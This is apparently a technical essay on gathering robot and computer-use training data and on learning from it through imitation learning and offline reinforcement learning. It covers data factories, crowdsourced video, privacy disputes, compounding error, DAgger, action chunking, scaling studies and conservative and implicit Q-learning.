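Amirian and colleagues illustrate their video collection with a watchmaker who spends 15 minutes assembling and oiling a movement. Software labels the episode with a description, a difficulty grade and a family of actions. These labels describe the job but don't rate how well the watchmaker did it. The real test of the oiling is how well the watch keeps time months or years later, when the recording is already in a dataset and the watch is with its owner.

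Even when the result of an action is known quickly and with certainty, it may not be clear what the reward should be. Suppose a hospital wants to train an agent on its records of cancer treatment. One drug extends patients' lives by three months on average but makes them feel wretched for most of that time. Whether the agent learns to prescribe it depends on how the reward weighs survival against comfort. Patients and doctors disagree among themselves about this, so the hospital has to choose a formula before it can use the records for reinforcement learning. Imitation learning needs no such formula, but the agent copies whatever trade-offs the doctors made.

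### Actions that belong to one machine or program

Movements recorded on a robot lose much of their value when that robot becomes obsolete. *What a Robot-Hour Actually Costs* assumes that a humanoid costing 308,100 yuan lasts three years, and calls even five years generous for a machine whose data doesn't carry over to other bodies. A company that switches to a new hand or a longer arm may have to collect its data again. Human video isn't tied to a particular robot, but developers still have to convert a person's movements into ones a robot can make.

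Software changes faster than robots do, which can make logs of its use outdated. A log might show that an employee approved an invoice by clicking 840 pixels across and 310 down the screen. After a redesign, that point may hold a "delete" button or nothing. A log that also includes the button's name or a picture of the screen stays useful longer, because a model can learn to look for the button. But this richer log also captures whatever else was on the screen.

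### Privacy, consent and ownership

Meta's own staff objected when the company tried to record how they use computers. In April 2026 it announced the Model Capability Initiative, a tool that would log employees' keystrokes and mouse clicks to train AI models. According to Toohey (2026), in *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt*, the company argued that models meant to help with computer tasks need examples of how people use computers. More than 1,500 people signed a petition against the tool. By early June Meta was letting staff pause the logging for up to 30 minutes at a time or ask for an exemption. Later that month Meta paused it entirely because, according to Washenko (2026), in *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program*, the programme had let the entire company see sensitive data. Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The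 plan backfired* (2026) described the programme as suspended in mid-September.

Collectors can remove private material, but this also removes information. For their collection of skilled work, Amirian and colleagues used models to find children, other people's faces, and private text on documents, screens, cards and licence plates, then cut the flagged passages and five seconds on either side. This seems a reasonable way to protect people, but if a mechanic reads a fault code off a screen and then reaches for a particular part, the recording may show the reaching without the reason for it.

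Ownership terms restrict who can use the data after it is recorded. EconoTimes, citing ChinaTalk, reports that buyers specify the lighting, backgrounds and movements they want, and that exclusive terms may stop a vendor from selling the same footage to anyone else. A second developer then has to pay for another recording of the same chore, whereas any developer can train on the same public web page. The people in the recordings have little say. 易 writes that many of Zhang Li's colleagues don't much care where their videos end up and know only that they earn a bit more.

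### What a perfect log still lacks

Even if a hospital overcame all of these problems, its data would be incomplete. Its log could include every test, dose and outcome, with every patient's consent and universal agreement that the aim is to keep patients alive, but it would not show what would have happened to each patient under a different treatment. A robot's trajectory has the same limitation, because it records only the results of the actions the robot took.

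Researchers could instead compare patients who received a drug with patients who didn't, but the comparison can be badly misleading. Suppose 1,000 patients have an infection, half of them severe cases and half mild. The drug lowers the risk of death from 50% to 40% in severe cases and from 10% to 5% in mild ones. Doctors sensibly give it mostly to the sickest patients.

| Patients | Treated | Of whom died | Untreated | Of whom died |
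|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 severely ill | 400 | 160 (40%) | 100 | 50 (50%) |
| 500 mildly ill | 100 | 5 (5%) | 400 | 40 (10%) |
| All 1,000 | 500 | 165 (33%) | 500 | 90 (18%) |

The drug helps both groups, but it looks deadly in the bottom row, where 33% of treated patients died compared with 18% of untreated patients. Sick patients were more likely both to get the drug and to die, so the overall comparison mixes the effect of their illness with the effect of the drug, which is called confounding.

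Suppose we use these records to evaluate a new policy before trying it. Judging by the bottom row, treating nobody would lower the death rate from the 25.5% seen under the doctors to 18%, but the true rate would be 30%. Treating everybody would appear to raise the death rate to 33%, but the true rate would be 22.5%. An agent trained to minimise deaths using only the bottom row would withhold a drug that works.

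The remedy is to compare like with like and then weight each group by its size. If $x$ stands for severity and $\pi(x)$ for the treatment that the new policy gives at that severity, the estimate is

$$\text{deaths under } \pi = \sum_x P(x)\; P(\text{death} \mid x,\, \pi(x))$$

For treating everybody, this gives 0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.05, which is 22.5%, the correct answer.

The remedy works only if the log includes severity. A doctor may judge it partly from a patient's colour or breathing and never write that down. The analyst then has only the bottom row, and more patients would make that estimate more precise without correcting it. The remedy also fails if doctors treated every severe case, because the log then has no untreated severe patients to compare with. This lack of coverage matters a great deal for offline reinforcement learning. Randomising the treatment would remove the confounding,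 because treatment would no longer depend on how ill a patient is. But it would mean experimenting on patients, which the hospital hoped to avoid by using old records.

Relevant data are even scarcer when a policy must make a sequence of decisions. Suppose doctors adjust a patient's treatment every four hours for three days, which is 18 decisions, and a new policy would agree with them 80% of the time, independently at each decision. Only 0.8 to the power of 18, or about 1.8%, of patients would have received exactly the sequence that the new policy would have chosen. Of 1,000 patients, only about 18 would provide direct evidence about the new policy. Statistical methods can also use the partial matches, but only with stronger assumptions about how patients respond.

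Recordings of manual work can also leave out the reasons for an action. A machinist who feels the cloth slipping pulls harder, and the video shows the pull but not the slip. Teleoperation has an advantage here, at least for vision. Trainers at the Liuzhou centre wear headsets that let them see from the robot's perspective, so they can't easily act on something that only a person standing in the room would notice. As Potter points out, operators often can't feel what the robot is touching either, which makes their movements clumsier but also keeps them from acting on sensations missing from the recording.

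### How companies collected data in 2025 and 2026

China had more than 70 data factories, or "training grounds", open at the end of June 2026 and over 40 more planned or under construction, according to Xinhua's *China rolls out AI "classrooms" to fuel humanoid robot boom* (2026). One in Beijing has full-size replicas of 16 settings, including factory work and elder care, according to the Beijing government's *China's Largest Humanoid Robot Training Center Opens in Beijing* (2025). A replica removes the danger and most of the privacy problem, since a robot that drops a tray there harms nobody and its cameras film only staff. Sharing the equipment also spares smaller firms some of the expense. The founder of a robot company in Hangzhou told Xinhua that training data for a single application used to cost tens of millions of yuan.

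Data-collection factories remain expensive to run, and the head of the robot company Unbounded Dynamics told Yicai Global that these replicas lack the atmosphere and complexity of real factories and shops. Their published output figures also deserve some caution. Xinhua's *humanoid robot training facility in Cixi, China's Zhejiang* (2026) reports that 40 robots can generate over 30,000 hours a year, which would be about two hours per robot every day, more than three times what AgiBot's busy station managed. And although a data-collection factory is one of the few places where an operator could safely record bad actions and their results, the Shandong site gives its collectors no reason to do so, because it doesn't count the time they spend on failed takes.

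Instrumented grippers, handheld pincers that record their own movements, let people collect data without a robot. *AoE* puts the equipment at $300 to $800 per person, a small fraction of the price of a teleoperation station. The Standard's *China's embodied AI boom fuels demand for human-collected training data* reports pay of around 20 yuan an hour, or 200 yuan a day. The collector can feel the object through the handle and work in an ordinary kitchen. The recordings suit robots with a similar pincer, though a particular arm may be unable to make some of the movements, and they are less useful for a robot with five fingers.

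Gig workers with cameras supply the largest volumes. The Chinese retailer JD.com plans to collect 10 million hours in two years from up to 600,000 people, 易 reports, and Scroll.in breaks the 600,000 down into 100,000 employees and 500,000 outsiders. That is only about 17 hours per person, so the plan depends on recruiting more people than any robot project could equip. Because they film their own homes and workplaces, the recordings should be far more varied than a factory's. Memories.ai, a startup in San Francisco, told Shao that its contributors recorded more than a million hours in the first month of its platform's trial. Buyers evidently want the material, since Maxinsights, which pays people to film themselves cooking and folding clothes, says its annualised revenue rose from $1 million to $250 million in a year, according to TMTPost's *对话Maxinsights*.

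This method needs no robot or prepared room, and its data are much less uniform. But human bodies still differ from robots', and data quality is harder to control because collectors vary in skill and the industry has no common formats or standards, according to Gasgoo's *Tech Giants Turn to “Crowdsourced Data Collection” to Train Robots*. Alan Fern, a robotics professor at Oregon State University, called the use of human video to prepare robots for arbitrary environments "just very unproven", according to EconoTimes, which cites the magazine Rest of World. Collectors also bear some of the financial risk. On one Chinese platform, they rent the camera for 19 to 39 yuan a day and earn a basic 20 yuan for each hour of video that passes inspection, so someone who records only one acceptable hour a day could lose money.

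Recording computer work needs no new hardware, and differences between human and robot bodies don't matter because an agent can use the same screen, mouse and keyboard as the employee. In principle, office work should be the easiest kind of interactive data to collect in bulk. Yet Meta's programme stopped within about two months, even though the company had the computers, the engineers and a large workforce. If it had continued, the logs would still have lacked most of the rewards. A log of somebody answering email for an hour may include every key press, but it doesn't record which replies were good.

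## Imitation learning: what copying recorded behaviour can achieve

Behaviour cloning can use an hour of logged email even if nothing marks which replies were good, because it needs only what the person saw and what they did next. Its loss is the average of $-\log \pi(a \mid s)$ over the recorded steps, which is lowest when the model gives high probability to what the demonstrator did. Nobody has to define success, which helps with skills that are easy to show and hard to specify, such as how firmly to grasp a wet cup, an example from the survey *Physical AI* (2026).

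This loss treats each step separately. In training, the state at step 121 results from the operator's action at step 120, whatever the model would have done. Once the policy controls the robot, its own actions determine the next state.

### How small errors compound

*An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) describes a racing game in which a person steers a car round a track while a program records the screen and the steering angle. A simple model learns to predict the angle from the screen. It predicts well even on recordings it was not trained on, but when it drives, it fails three or four times a lap, and no amount of extra recording fixes this. A small steering error takes the car towards the edge of the track, where the person rarely drove. The recordings contain few views from there, so the next prediction is worse, and soon the car is off the track.

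Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how much this can cost. Suppose a copy picks the wrong action with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step, as long as it stays in situations that the expert visits, and each wrong action costs one point. If a mistake had no effect on what followed, a task of $T$ steps would cost $\varepsilon T$ points on average. Now suppose that a single mistake takes the copy somewhere unfamiliar, and every later action is wrong too. The chance that the first mistake comes at step $t$ is at most $\varepsilon$, and it then costs all the steps from there to the end. Adding these up gives

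$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon\,(T-t+1) = \varepsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2}$$

This grows with the square of $T$, and the result is usually stated without the half, as order $\varepsilon T^2$. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $T = 100$, an agent whose errors don't compound loses 0.1 points per run, or one wrong action in every ten runs. If errors do compound, $\varepsilon T^2$ gives 10 wrong actions per run, a hundred times as many, though the sum itself gives about 5. Doubling the task to 200 steps doubles the first figure to 0.2 and quadruples the $\varepsilon T^2$ figure to 40.

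Bagnell adds that $T$ should be the number of steps over which one mistake can do harm. The cup task takes about 324 steps, but a gripper that misses by a centimetre can usually try again, so the task's effective horizon may be much shorter.

### Asking the expert for corrections

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". It has four steps:

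1. Train a first policy on ordinary demonstrations.
2. Let the policy drive, and have the expert give the action they would have taken in each situation it reaches. These answers go into a dataset and do not move the car.
3. Add them to all the earlier examples and train a new policy on the whole set.
4. Repeat.

When the policy drifts towards the edge of the track, DAgger adds the expert's advice for that position to the training data. In the racing game, this soon reduced failures to nearly zero per lap with the same number of expert examples.

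The extra factor of $T$ disappears because $\varepsilon$ now measures the error rate in situations that the policy itself gets into. Over $T$ steps the policy makes about $\varepsilon T$ mistakes. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) uses $\mu$ for the largest loss a single wrong action can cause if the expert takes over straight afterwards, so the total loss is about $\mu\varepsilon T$. If a swerve loses at most three points when the expert corrects it, the total in the example above is 0.3. If one mistake can ruin everything that follows, as when a robot drops a glass, $\mu$ can be as large as $T$ and the total returns to $\varepsilon T^2$. DAgger therefore helps most where an expert can recover from mistakes. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) reports a 2020 proof that the quadratic loss is unavoidable in the worst case, even for a learner that can query the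 expert.

A fixed dataset of ordinary demonstrations can't do the same job, because the situations it would need to cover depend on the copy's own mistakes, which nobody knows until the copy exists. Recording every possible situation in advance is impractical because, as Bagnell points out, the set of possible images is very large. DAgger needs an expert on call while a robot or car runs an imperfect policy. It therefore produces new interactive data and loses the main attraction of imitation, which is learning from existing records.

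### Conditions that remove the horizon penalty

The quadratic result holds $\varepsilon$ fixed as the task gets longer, whereas Foster and colleagues hold the number of demonstrations fixed. If the expert follows one rule throughout, a longer demonstration contains more examples of that rule, so a bad copy is easier to detect.

A simplified version of their argument, for an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation, takes only a few lines. Let $\Pi$ be the set of policies that the model could turn into, and suppose that the expert's own policy is one of them. Take a candidate that departs from the expert somewhere in a fraction $p$ of runs. The chance that $n$ demonstrations all fail to expose it is $(1-p)^n$, which is at most $e^{-pn}$. Allowing for every candidate in $\Pi$, and accepting a probability $\delta$ of bad luck, any policy that matches all the demonstrations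 departs from the expert in at most this fraction of runs:

$$p \le \frac{\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

With a million candidates, 1,000 demonstrations and a 1% chance that the bound fails, $p$ is at most 1.8%. This figure is the same for tasks of 100 or 10,000 steps because the formula doesn't include the number of steps. A neural network has far more than a million possible settings, so the bound is much looser in practice, but it still doesn't depend on task length.

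Foster and colleagues prove the general result for behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss given above, under several conditions. The model must be able to represent the expert's policy. The same rule must apply at every step, since learning a separate rule for each step adds a factor of $T$. The total reward for an episode must stay bounded as the episode gets longer, as it does when a task earns 1 for success and 0 for failure. If rewards accumulate at every step, the lost reward grows in proportion to $T$, which is still better than $T^2$. If the expert's actions vary at random, the growth can again be quadratic.

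Experiments also tested the prediction by cloning policies trained with reinforcement learning, one for a simulated walking robot and one for an Atari game. When rewards were scaled so that longer episodes were not worth more, the performance gap between the clone and the expert didn't grow with episode length.

The first condition often fails outside such tests. The machinist pulls by feel, so a policy that receives only video cannot represent the machinist's rule. It will make errors that more demonstrations will not remove.

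### Actions measured in millimetres

Foster and colleagues' argument requires the copy to take exactly the expert's action. A copy can do that when it chooses among a few joystick positions, but a robot arm that should move 10 millimetres will move 10.1 or 9.9. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that these errors can grow exponentially with the number of steps. If every step magnifies a deviation by 10%, an error of 0.1 millimetres becomes 1.4 metres after 100 steps.

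Their more surprising result is that a smooth, consistent copy of a smooth, consistent expert can suffer exponentially growing error even in stable systems, where disturbances die away by themselves. The proof uses two systems that produce indistinguishable demonstrations. Each has its own expert, whose corrections keep that system steady but would destabilise the other. A learner that closely imitates the corrections will therefore destabilise at least one of the systems. In a simulation based on this idea, every learned policy did worse over time than applying no control at all. The theoretical result covers any method that learns only from expert recordings, including offline reinforcement learning.

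This is a worst case in a system designed to be difficult. Foster and colleagues' walking robot also had continuous actions but showed no horizon penalty. Simchowitz and colleagues list several ways to avoid the problem, including policies that depend on more than the current state, policies whose randomness varies with the situation, and demonstrations spread widely enough around the expert's usual path. When the system itself is unstable, as a balancing robot is, changing the learning method does not help, and the demonstrations have to change.

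### Committing to several actions at once

Robot engineers had already found one of these workarounds by experiment. In action chunking, the policy predicts a sequence of actions from a single observation and carries out some or all of them before taking another observation. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly every large robot policy since 2023 has used action chunking.

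A robot trained by imitation can do better if it carries out a chunk of several actions before looking again. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) explain in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that a policy that reacts at every step also reacts to its own errors, which can make them worse. During a chunk it doesn't react to them, and in a stable system they fade. Many robot arms are stable in this sense because a fast low-level controller moves the arm to whatever position the policy commands.

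For unstable systems, Zhang and colleagues recommend adding random noise to the expert's movements during some of the demonstrations, so that the dataset includes the expert recovering from small disturbances. In a simulated running task, this worked about as well as methods that repeatedly query the expert. A fixed dataset can therefore contain the corrections that DAgger gathers, at least for small errors, but whoever records the data has to plan for them, so logs kept for other reasons won't include them.

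Lazzati and colleagues measured the benefit on standard simulated tasks, including Libero-90, a set of 90 tasks with 50 successful human demonstrations each. They compared policies that choose one action at a time with chunked policies and with "delayed" policies, which also choose one action at a time but base it on an observation from several steps earlier.

| Simulated tasks | One action at a time | Chunks | Delayed observation |
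|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 | 68.9% | 89.2% | 94.0% |
| Libero-10 | 19.8% | 88.7% | 86.8% |
| Robomimic, hanging a tool | 28.0% | 75.2% | 51.6% |
| Robomimic, transport | 3.3% | 12.6% | 7.9% |

The success of delayed policies suggests that much of the benefit of chunking comes from using older observations. An earlier state has had less time to drift from the expert's path, so it is more like the states the model was trained on. People also pause in ways that a single observation can't explain. Demonstrators opening a drawer stopped briefly at the handle, and a policy that sees only the current state can't tell how long it has been waiting. Chunking still clearly outperformed delayed policies on the tool-hanging task. Lazzati and colleagues attribute this to a third effect, in which the policy effectively combines many predictions made from observations of different ages, making it more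 robust.

In their theory, the worst-case cost for an arm that goes directly to each commanded position grows with $T^2$, where $T$ is the task length, if the policy acts one step at a time, and with $T^2/k$ if it acts in chunks of $k$ actions. Ten-step chunks would therefore cut the cost tenfold, but it would still grow with the square of the task length. In practice, even with chunks, the policy failed about seven times out of eight on the transport task.

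### A copy is only as good as the demonstrator

Compounding error makes a copy worse than its demonstrator, and removing that error completely would only make the copy as good as the demonstrator. The guarantees above all measure distance from the expert, and Foster and colleagues state that their expert can be any policy, even a bad one. If slow remote controls make an operator take 34 seconds to fold a box, a perfect clone also takes 34 seconds. Recording a thousand more hours of the same operator would make a clone more faithful but leave it just as slow.

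A model trained by imitation can sometimes do slightly better than a careless demonstrator, because occasional slips look like noise and the model may learn the usual action instead. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) study this effect in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*. They consider an expert whose intended policy is good but who does something else with probability $\eta$ at each step, and ask how many recordings a learner needs to match the intended policy.

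If the expert sometimes slips, the number of recorded demonstrations needed to learn flawless behaviour can grow exponentially with the length of the task. With a 5% chance of a slip at each step, only about one 100-step demonstration in 170 has no slips, and only one 200-step demonstration in 28,500. The recordings therefore contain almost none of the situations that a flawless expert would reach late in the task. If the learner can instead act for itself and ask the same error-prone expert what to do at each step, the number of rounds needed grows only polynomially. Sriraman and colleagues first prove this for a learner that knows how often the expert slips and what the slips look like, but learners rarely know this about real operators. In their experiments with language models doing arithmetic, learners that could ask the expert did much better than those that only copied when the expert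 was noisy.

Imitation needs good demonstrations, and these results suggest that how good they must be depends on the length of the task. A demonstrator who is right 95% of the time is probably good enough for a task with ten decisions. But over hundreds of decisions, small errors in the demonstrations matter as much as small errors in copying them.

### What happens with more demonstrations

This theory does not settle how well imitation works with many demonstrations of many different tasks. Gato, which Reed and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022, was the early case for optimism. As Liu and colleagues describe it, Gato was a single model trained to continue sequences of expert behaviour from many sources, and it could control a robot arm, play Atari games and answer questions about pictures. It showed that one network could learn many skills by imitation. Liu and colleagues objected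 to the cost of the demonstrations.

The earlier point that variety matters more than length comes from *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Lin et al., 2024), a study of what kind of additional data improves a policy. Lin and colleagues collected over 40,000 demonstrations with handheld grippers and ran more than 15,000 trials on real robots. For their two main tasks, pouring water and placing a computer mouse on its pad, they separately varied the number of environments, objects and demonstrations. They then tested each policy in environments or with objects that were not in its training data.

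The shortfall from a perfect score fell roughly as a power law as the number of environments or objects increased. With 16 environments and four objects in each, performance levelled off at about 800 of the over 6,400 available demonstrations. New environments were harder to handle than new objects.

They then tested a recipe on two further tasks, folding towels and unplugging a charger, using 32 environments with a different object and 50 demonstrations in each. Four people collected the data in an afternoon, and the policies succeeded 87.5% and 90% of the time in eight new environments with new objects. This is good evidence that imitation doesn't always need enormous datasets.

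The study by Lin and colleagues is much weaker evidence about foundation agents. Each policy did one task, and they left out generalisation to new tasks because they thought it would require data from thousands of tasks. Even on a single task, very high scores may need far more data. The mouse task reached a score of about 0.93 with 32 environment-object pairs, but they estimate that 0.99 would take 1,191. At 50 demonstrations per pair, that is nearly 60,000 demonstrations for one simple task, and the estimate extrapolates far beyond the six data points behind it. The method also relied on a vision model pretrained on other images. When they trained the same model from scratch, the water-pouring score fell from 0.90 to 0.03.

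### Pretraining by predicting actions

Generalist has tested what happens when the demonstrations cover millions of activities. Its GEN-0 models learn from the company's huge collection of recordings from wearable devices, and engineers then fine-tune them on particular jobs. The company found that the error on a new job followed

$$L(D) = \left(\frac{D_c}{D}\right)^{\alpha}$$

where $D$ is the number of action trajectories in pretraining, and $D_c$ and $\alpha$ are constants fitted to each job. A power law of this kind is useful for planning, because a company can estimate how much more data it needs to reach a given error. The gains also depended on model size. Models with 1 billion parameters soon stopped benefiting from more data, while those with 6 and 7 billion continued to improve.

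$L$ is the error in predicting the next action, and the racing game shows why a low value doesn't guarantee good driving. Generalist therefore also ran blind comparisons on real robots. With only 5.6 hours of data for the job, models with more pretraining succeeded more often. The best results, up to 99% in some cases, came from combining full pretraining with more than 550 hours of data for the job.

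GEN-1 reached similar reliability with about one hour of robot data per job. Generalist compared it with GEN-0 and with a version of GEN-0 that had no pretraining:

| Task | GEN-0 without pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuums | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |
| Average | 19% | 64% | 99% |

The rise from 19% to 64% is the clearer evidence about pretraining on recorded behaviour, because the two versions differ mainly in whether they had it. The rise from 64% to 99% does not test imitation alone, because GEN-1 also had more data and computing power. Generalist lists reinforcement learning, guidance from people and new techniques for running the model as further causes. GEN-1 folds a box in about 12 seconds, against 34 for earlier models, and on some jobs it is faster than the demonstrations. Generalist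 attributes this speed partly to learning from experience, and imitation alone would not be expected to make a model faster than its demonstrations.

GEN-1.5 is closer to imitation in the everyday sense. A person demonstrates a task once, for 3 to 12 seconds, and the recording goes into the model's 30-second memory. The robot then attempts the task with no further training. Generalist reports an average success rate of 59% over ten tasks, such as opening jars, working zippers and taking money out of a wallet. Ten small updates to the model's parameters, using five minutes of demonstrations per task, raised the average to 83%.

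A single demonstration covers almost none of the situations that the robot will meet, so most of its competence must come from pretraining. In one trial, the demonstrators swept a block into a bowl with a brush. Given a dustpan, the robot used it to lift the block and tip it into the bowl, and Generalist found nothing similar in the pretraining data. This suggests that broad pretraining makes the robot less dependent on any particular demonstration. It doesn't show that the effect extends to long jobs, where errors have more time to accumulate. Generalist describes the tasks as simple and short, and skills learned from one example as more brittle than fine-tuned ones.

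### Driving, where recordings are plentiful

Every car with cameras and a human driver produces demonstrations, so driving is a good domain for studying what imitation lacks when data are plentiful. An open-loop test of a driving model compares its planned path with the one the human driver took. In a closed-loop test, the model drives, usually in a simulator, and its actions affect what happens next. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026) treats a low error on recorded driving as necessary but not sufficient for competence.

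Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, trained models on between 16 and 8,192 hours of driving from more than ten countries. In open-loop tests the models kept improving with more data, but with diminishing returns. The team estimated that reducing the error at the end of the predicted path by another 1% would take about 4,000 more hours, and that 5% would take about 273,000. A larger model needed only about 3,000 hours to match the smaller one trained on 8,192.

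The closed-loop tests gave a very different result. The task was to stay in lane on highways with little traffic, and the measure was the average distance before the car left the road area. It improved up to 256 hours of training data and then stayed at around one kilometre, although the largest dataset was 32 times as big. Altering the training images to look more like the simulator did not help, and neither did enlarging the part of the model that plans the path. (A later paper, *DriveVLA-W0* (2025), describes the study as finding steady gains in both kinds of test, which doesn't match the plateau that Naumann and colleagues report.)

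Naumann and colleagues attribute the plateau partly to distribution shift. In their data, 91.8% of the driving is lane keeping, and good lane keeping produces few examples of a car partly out of its lane. They suggest adding recovery manoeuvres to the training data, as DAgger does, or training the model while it drives. The models had at most about 32 million parameters, which is small, and the tests covered only two highway scenarios, so larger systems may not plateau at the same point.

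Waymo's *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025) gives a more favourable picture, with a closer match between open-loop and closed-loop results, according to *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026). The 2026 paper also cites another group's finding that adding rare scenarios improves models more than adding recordings at random. More data can evidently help a driving model, but another thousand hours of uneventful motorway driving probably won't.

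A second weakness is causal confusion, in which a model learns a pattern that predicts the driver's action but doesn't cause it. A car stopped at a red light is usually still stopped a moment later, so a model can predict most of the recording correctly by learning that stationary cars stay put, and then fail to move when the light turns green. Naumann and colleagues left the car's past movements out of their model's inputs for a similar reason. *DriveMLP* (2026) cites a case in which extra information about the car's own state lowered an imitation-trained planner's results in closed-loop tests by nearly 10 percentage points. More recordings of the same kind would contain the same misleading pattern.

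DriveMLP trained a small planner by reinforcement learning, so the planner learned from the consequences of its own steering. It coped much better with disturbances to its actions than leading imitation-trained planners did, and it needed less data. But the simulator replays recorded traffic, so other vehicles don't react to the planner, for example by braking when it cuts in front of them.

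## Offline reinforcement learning: how it works and what it requires of the data

The DriveMLP planner learned by practising in a simulator. Offline reinforcement learning uses only recordings, but the rewards in them can in principle let it outperform the people who made the recordings.

### Joining the good parts of different recordings

Suppose two operators each move a cup from a table to a plate. The task has three states: the cup is on the table, in the gripper or on the plate. One operator takes 2 seconds to grasp the cup and 10 seconds to place it, while the other takes 10 seconds to grasp it and 2 seconds to place it. The reward for each action is minus the number of seconds it takes, with no discounting.

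| | Grasp | Place | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| First operator | −2 | −10 | −12 |
| Second operator | −10 | −2 | −12 |
| Best combination | −2 | −2 | −4 |

A behaviour clone trained on both recordings picks each grasp and each placement half the time, so it also averages −12. Keeping only the better recording doesn't help, because the two are equally good. Q-learning finds the best combination by working backwards. Once the cup is in the gripper, the best recorded action is worth −2. A quick grasp adds another −2, for a total value of −4, while a slow grasp has a total value of −12. A policy that takes the highest-valued action in each state finishes in 4 seconds, which neither operator did.

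Researchers call this stitching. It can even use failed attempts. If a third operator grasps the cup well and then drops it, the first half of that recording is still worth learning from. But the recordings being combined have to pass through the same state. On a real robot, no two grasps leave the cup at exactly the same angle, so the critic, usually a neural network, has to treat similar states as equivalent.

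### How an untried action spoils the estimates

Q-learning uses recorded transitions, written $(s, a, r, s')$, where $s'$ is the next state. Training adjusts the critic's parameters $\theta$ to reduce the squared difference between its estimate and a target:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a,r,s')\sim D}\left[\left(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_{\hat\theta}(s',a') - Q_\theta(s,a)\right)^2\right]$$

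Here $\hat\theta$ is an older copy of the parameters, which keeps the target from moving at every update. The maximum includes actions that nobody in the data took.

The robot could also let go of the cup in mid-air, which neither operator did. Suppose the true value of this action is −60, for the time needed to sweep up and fetch another cup. A new critic's estimates often start near zero. Suppose its estimate for this action stays there, since nothing in the data lowers it.

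| Action with the cup in the gripper | True value | Critic's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Place quickly | −2 | −2 |
| Place slowly | −10 | −10 |
| Let go in mid-air | −60 | 0 |

The maximum is now 0 when it should be −2. The next update carries the error back a step, so the quick grasp is valued at −2 instead of −4 and the slow one at −10 instead of −12. In a longer task the error would continue back towards the start. With a discount of 0.99, more than a third of it would remain after 100 steps. The resulting policy grasps the cup quickly and drops it. Its estimated return is −2, but its true return is −62, about five times as bad as either operator's.

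An agent learning online would correct this by dropping one cup and receiving a reward of −60. An offline agent can't do that, as Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) explain in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. Longer training doesn't help, and neither do more recordings of careful operators, because none of them lets go of a cup in mid-air.

This can happen even if the critic is right on average, because the highest of several noisy estimates is usually too high. If ten actions are equally good and the critic's errors on them are independent, with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate will be about 1.5 too high on average. If that happens at every step, with a discount of 0.99, the excess can build up to about 150 over a long task.

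During training, only the actions are unfamiliar, because every state in the update comes from the dataset. Once the policy controls the robot, it can also drift into unfamiliar states, as a behavior-cloned policy does.

### Penalising unseen actions

Conservative Q-learning, the method in that 2020 paper, adds a penalty to the loss:

$$\alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{s\sim D}\left[\log \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)} - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\beta}\left[Q(s,a)\right]\right] + \frac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a,r,s')\sim D}\left[\left(y - Q(s,a)\right)^2\right]$$

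The last term is the ordinary squared error, with $y$ as the target. In the penalty, $\pi_\beta$ is the behaviour that produced the data, and the logarithm of the sum smoothly approximates the highest estimate in the state. Minimising the penalty lowers whichever estimates are highest and raises those of recorded actions. The penalty's strength is set by $\alpha$.

With the cup in the gripper, the estimates are −2 for the quick placement, −10 for the slow placement and 0 for letting go. The penalty pushes the estimate for letting go down with a weight of $0.88\alpha$, and pushes the estimates for the quick and slow placements up with weights of $0.38\alpha$ and $0.50\alpha$. The squared error keeps the two placement estimates close to their recorded outcomes, but letting go has no recorded outcome, so its estimate keeps falling. Once it is well below −2, the maximum is about −2 again and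 the estimate for the quick grasp returns to about −4.

Kumar, Zhou and colleagues prove that, with a large enough $\alpha$, the critic's estimate of a policy's value is very likely to be no higher than the true value. The necessary $\alpha$ shrinks as the dataset grows. In their experiments, the method often achieved two to five times the return of earlier offline methods, with the clearest gains on data from several sources.

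### Using only recorded actions

Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, avoid the problem by never asking the critic about an unrecorded action. They train a second model, $V(s)$, to estimate how good a state is if the agent picks one of the better recorded actions there:

$$\mathcal{L}_V = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\left[\,\left|\tau - \mathbf{1}(u<0)\right| u^2\,\right], \qquad u = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

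With $\tau = 0.5$ this is ordinary squared error, and $V$ becomes the average value of the recorded actions. With $\tau = 0.9$, an action better than $V$ counts nine times as much as a worse one, which pulls $V$ towards the best recorded action. The two placements are worth −2 and −10 and are equally common in the data, so $V$ is −6 at $\tau = 0.5$, −2.8 at 0.9 and −2.08 at 0.99. The calculation does not include letting go in mid-air. The sample code in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses $\tau = 0.7$, which would give −4.4.

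The critic then learns from the average outcome:

$$\mathcal{L}_Q = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a,r,s')\sim D}\left[\left(r + \gamma V(s') - Q(s,a)\right)^2\right]$$

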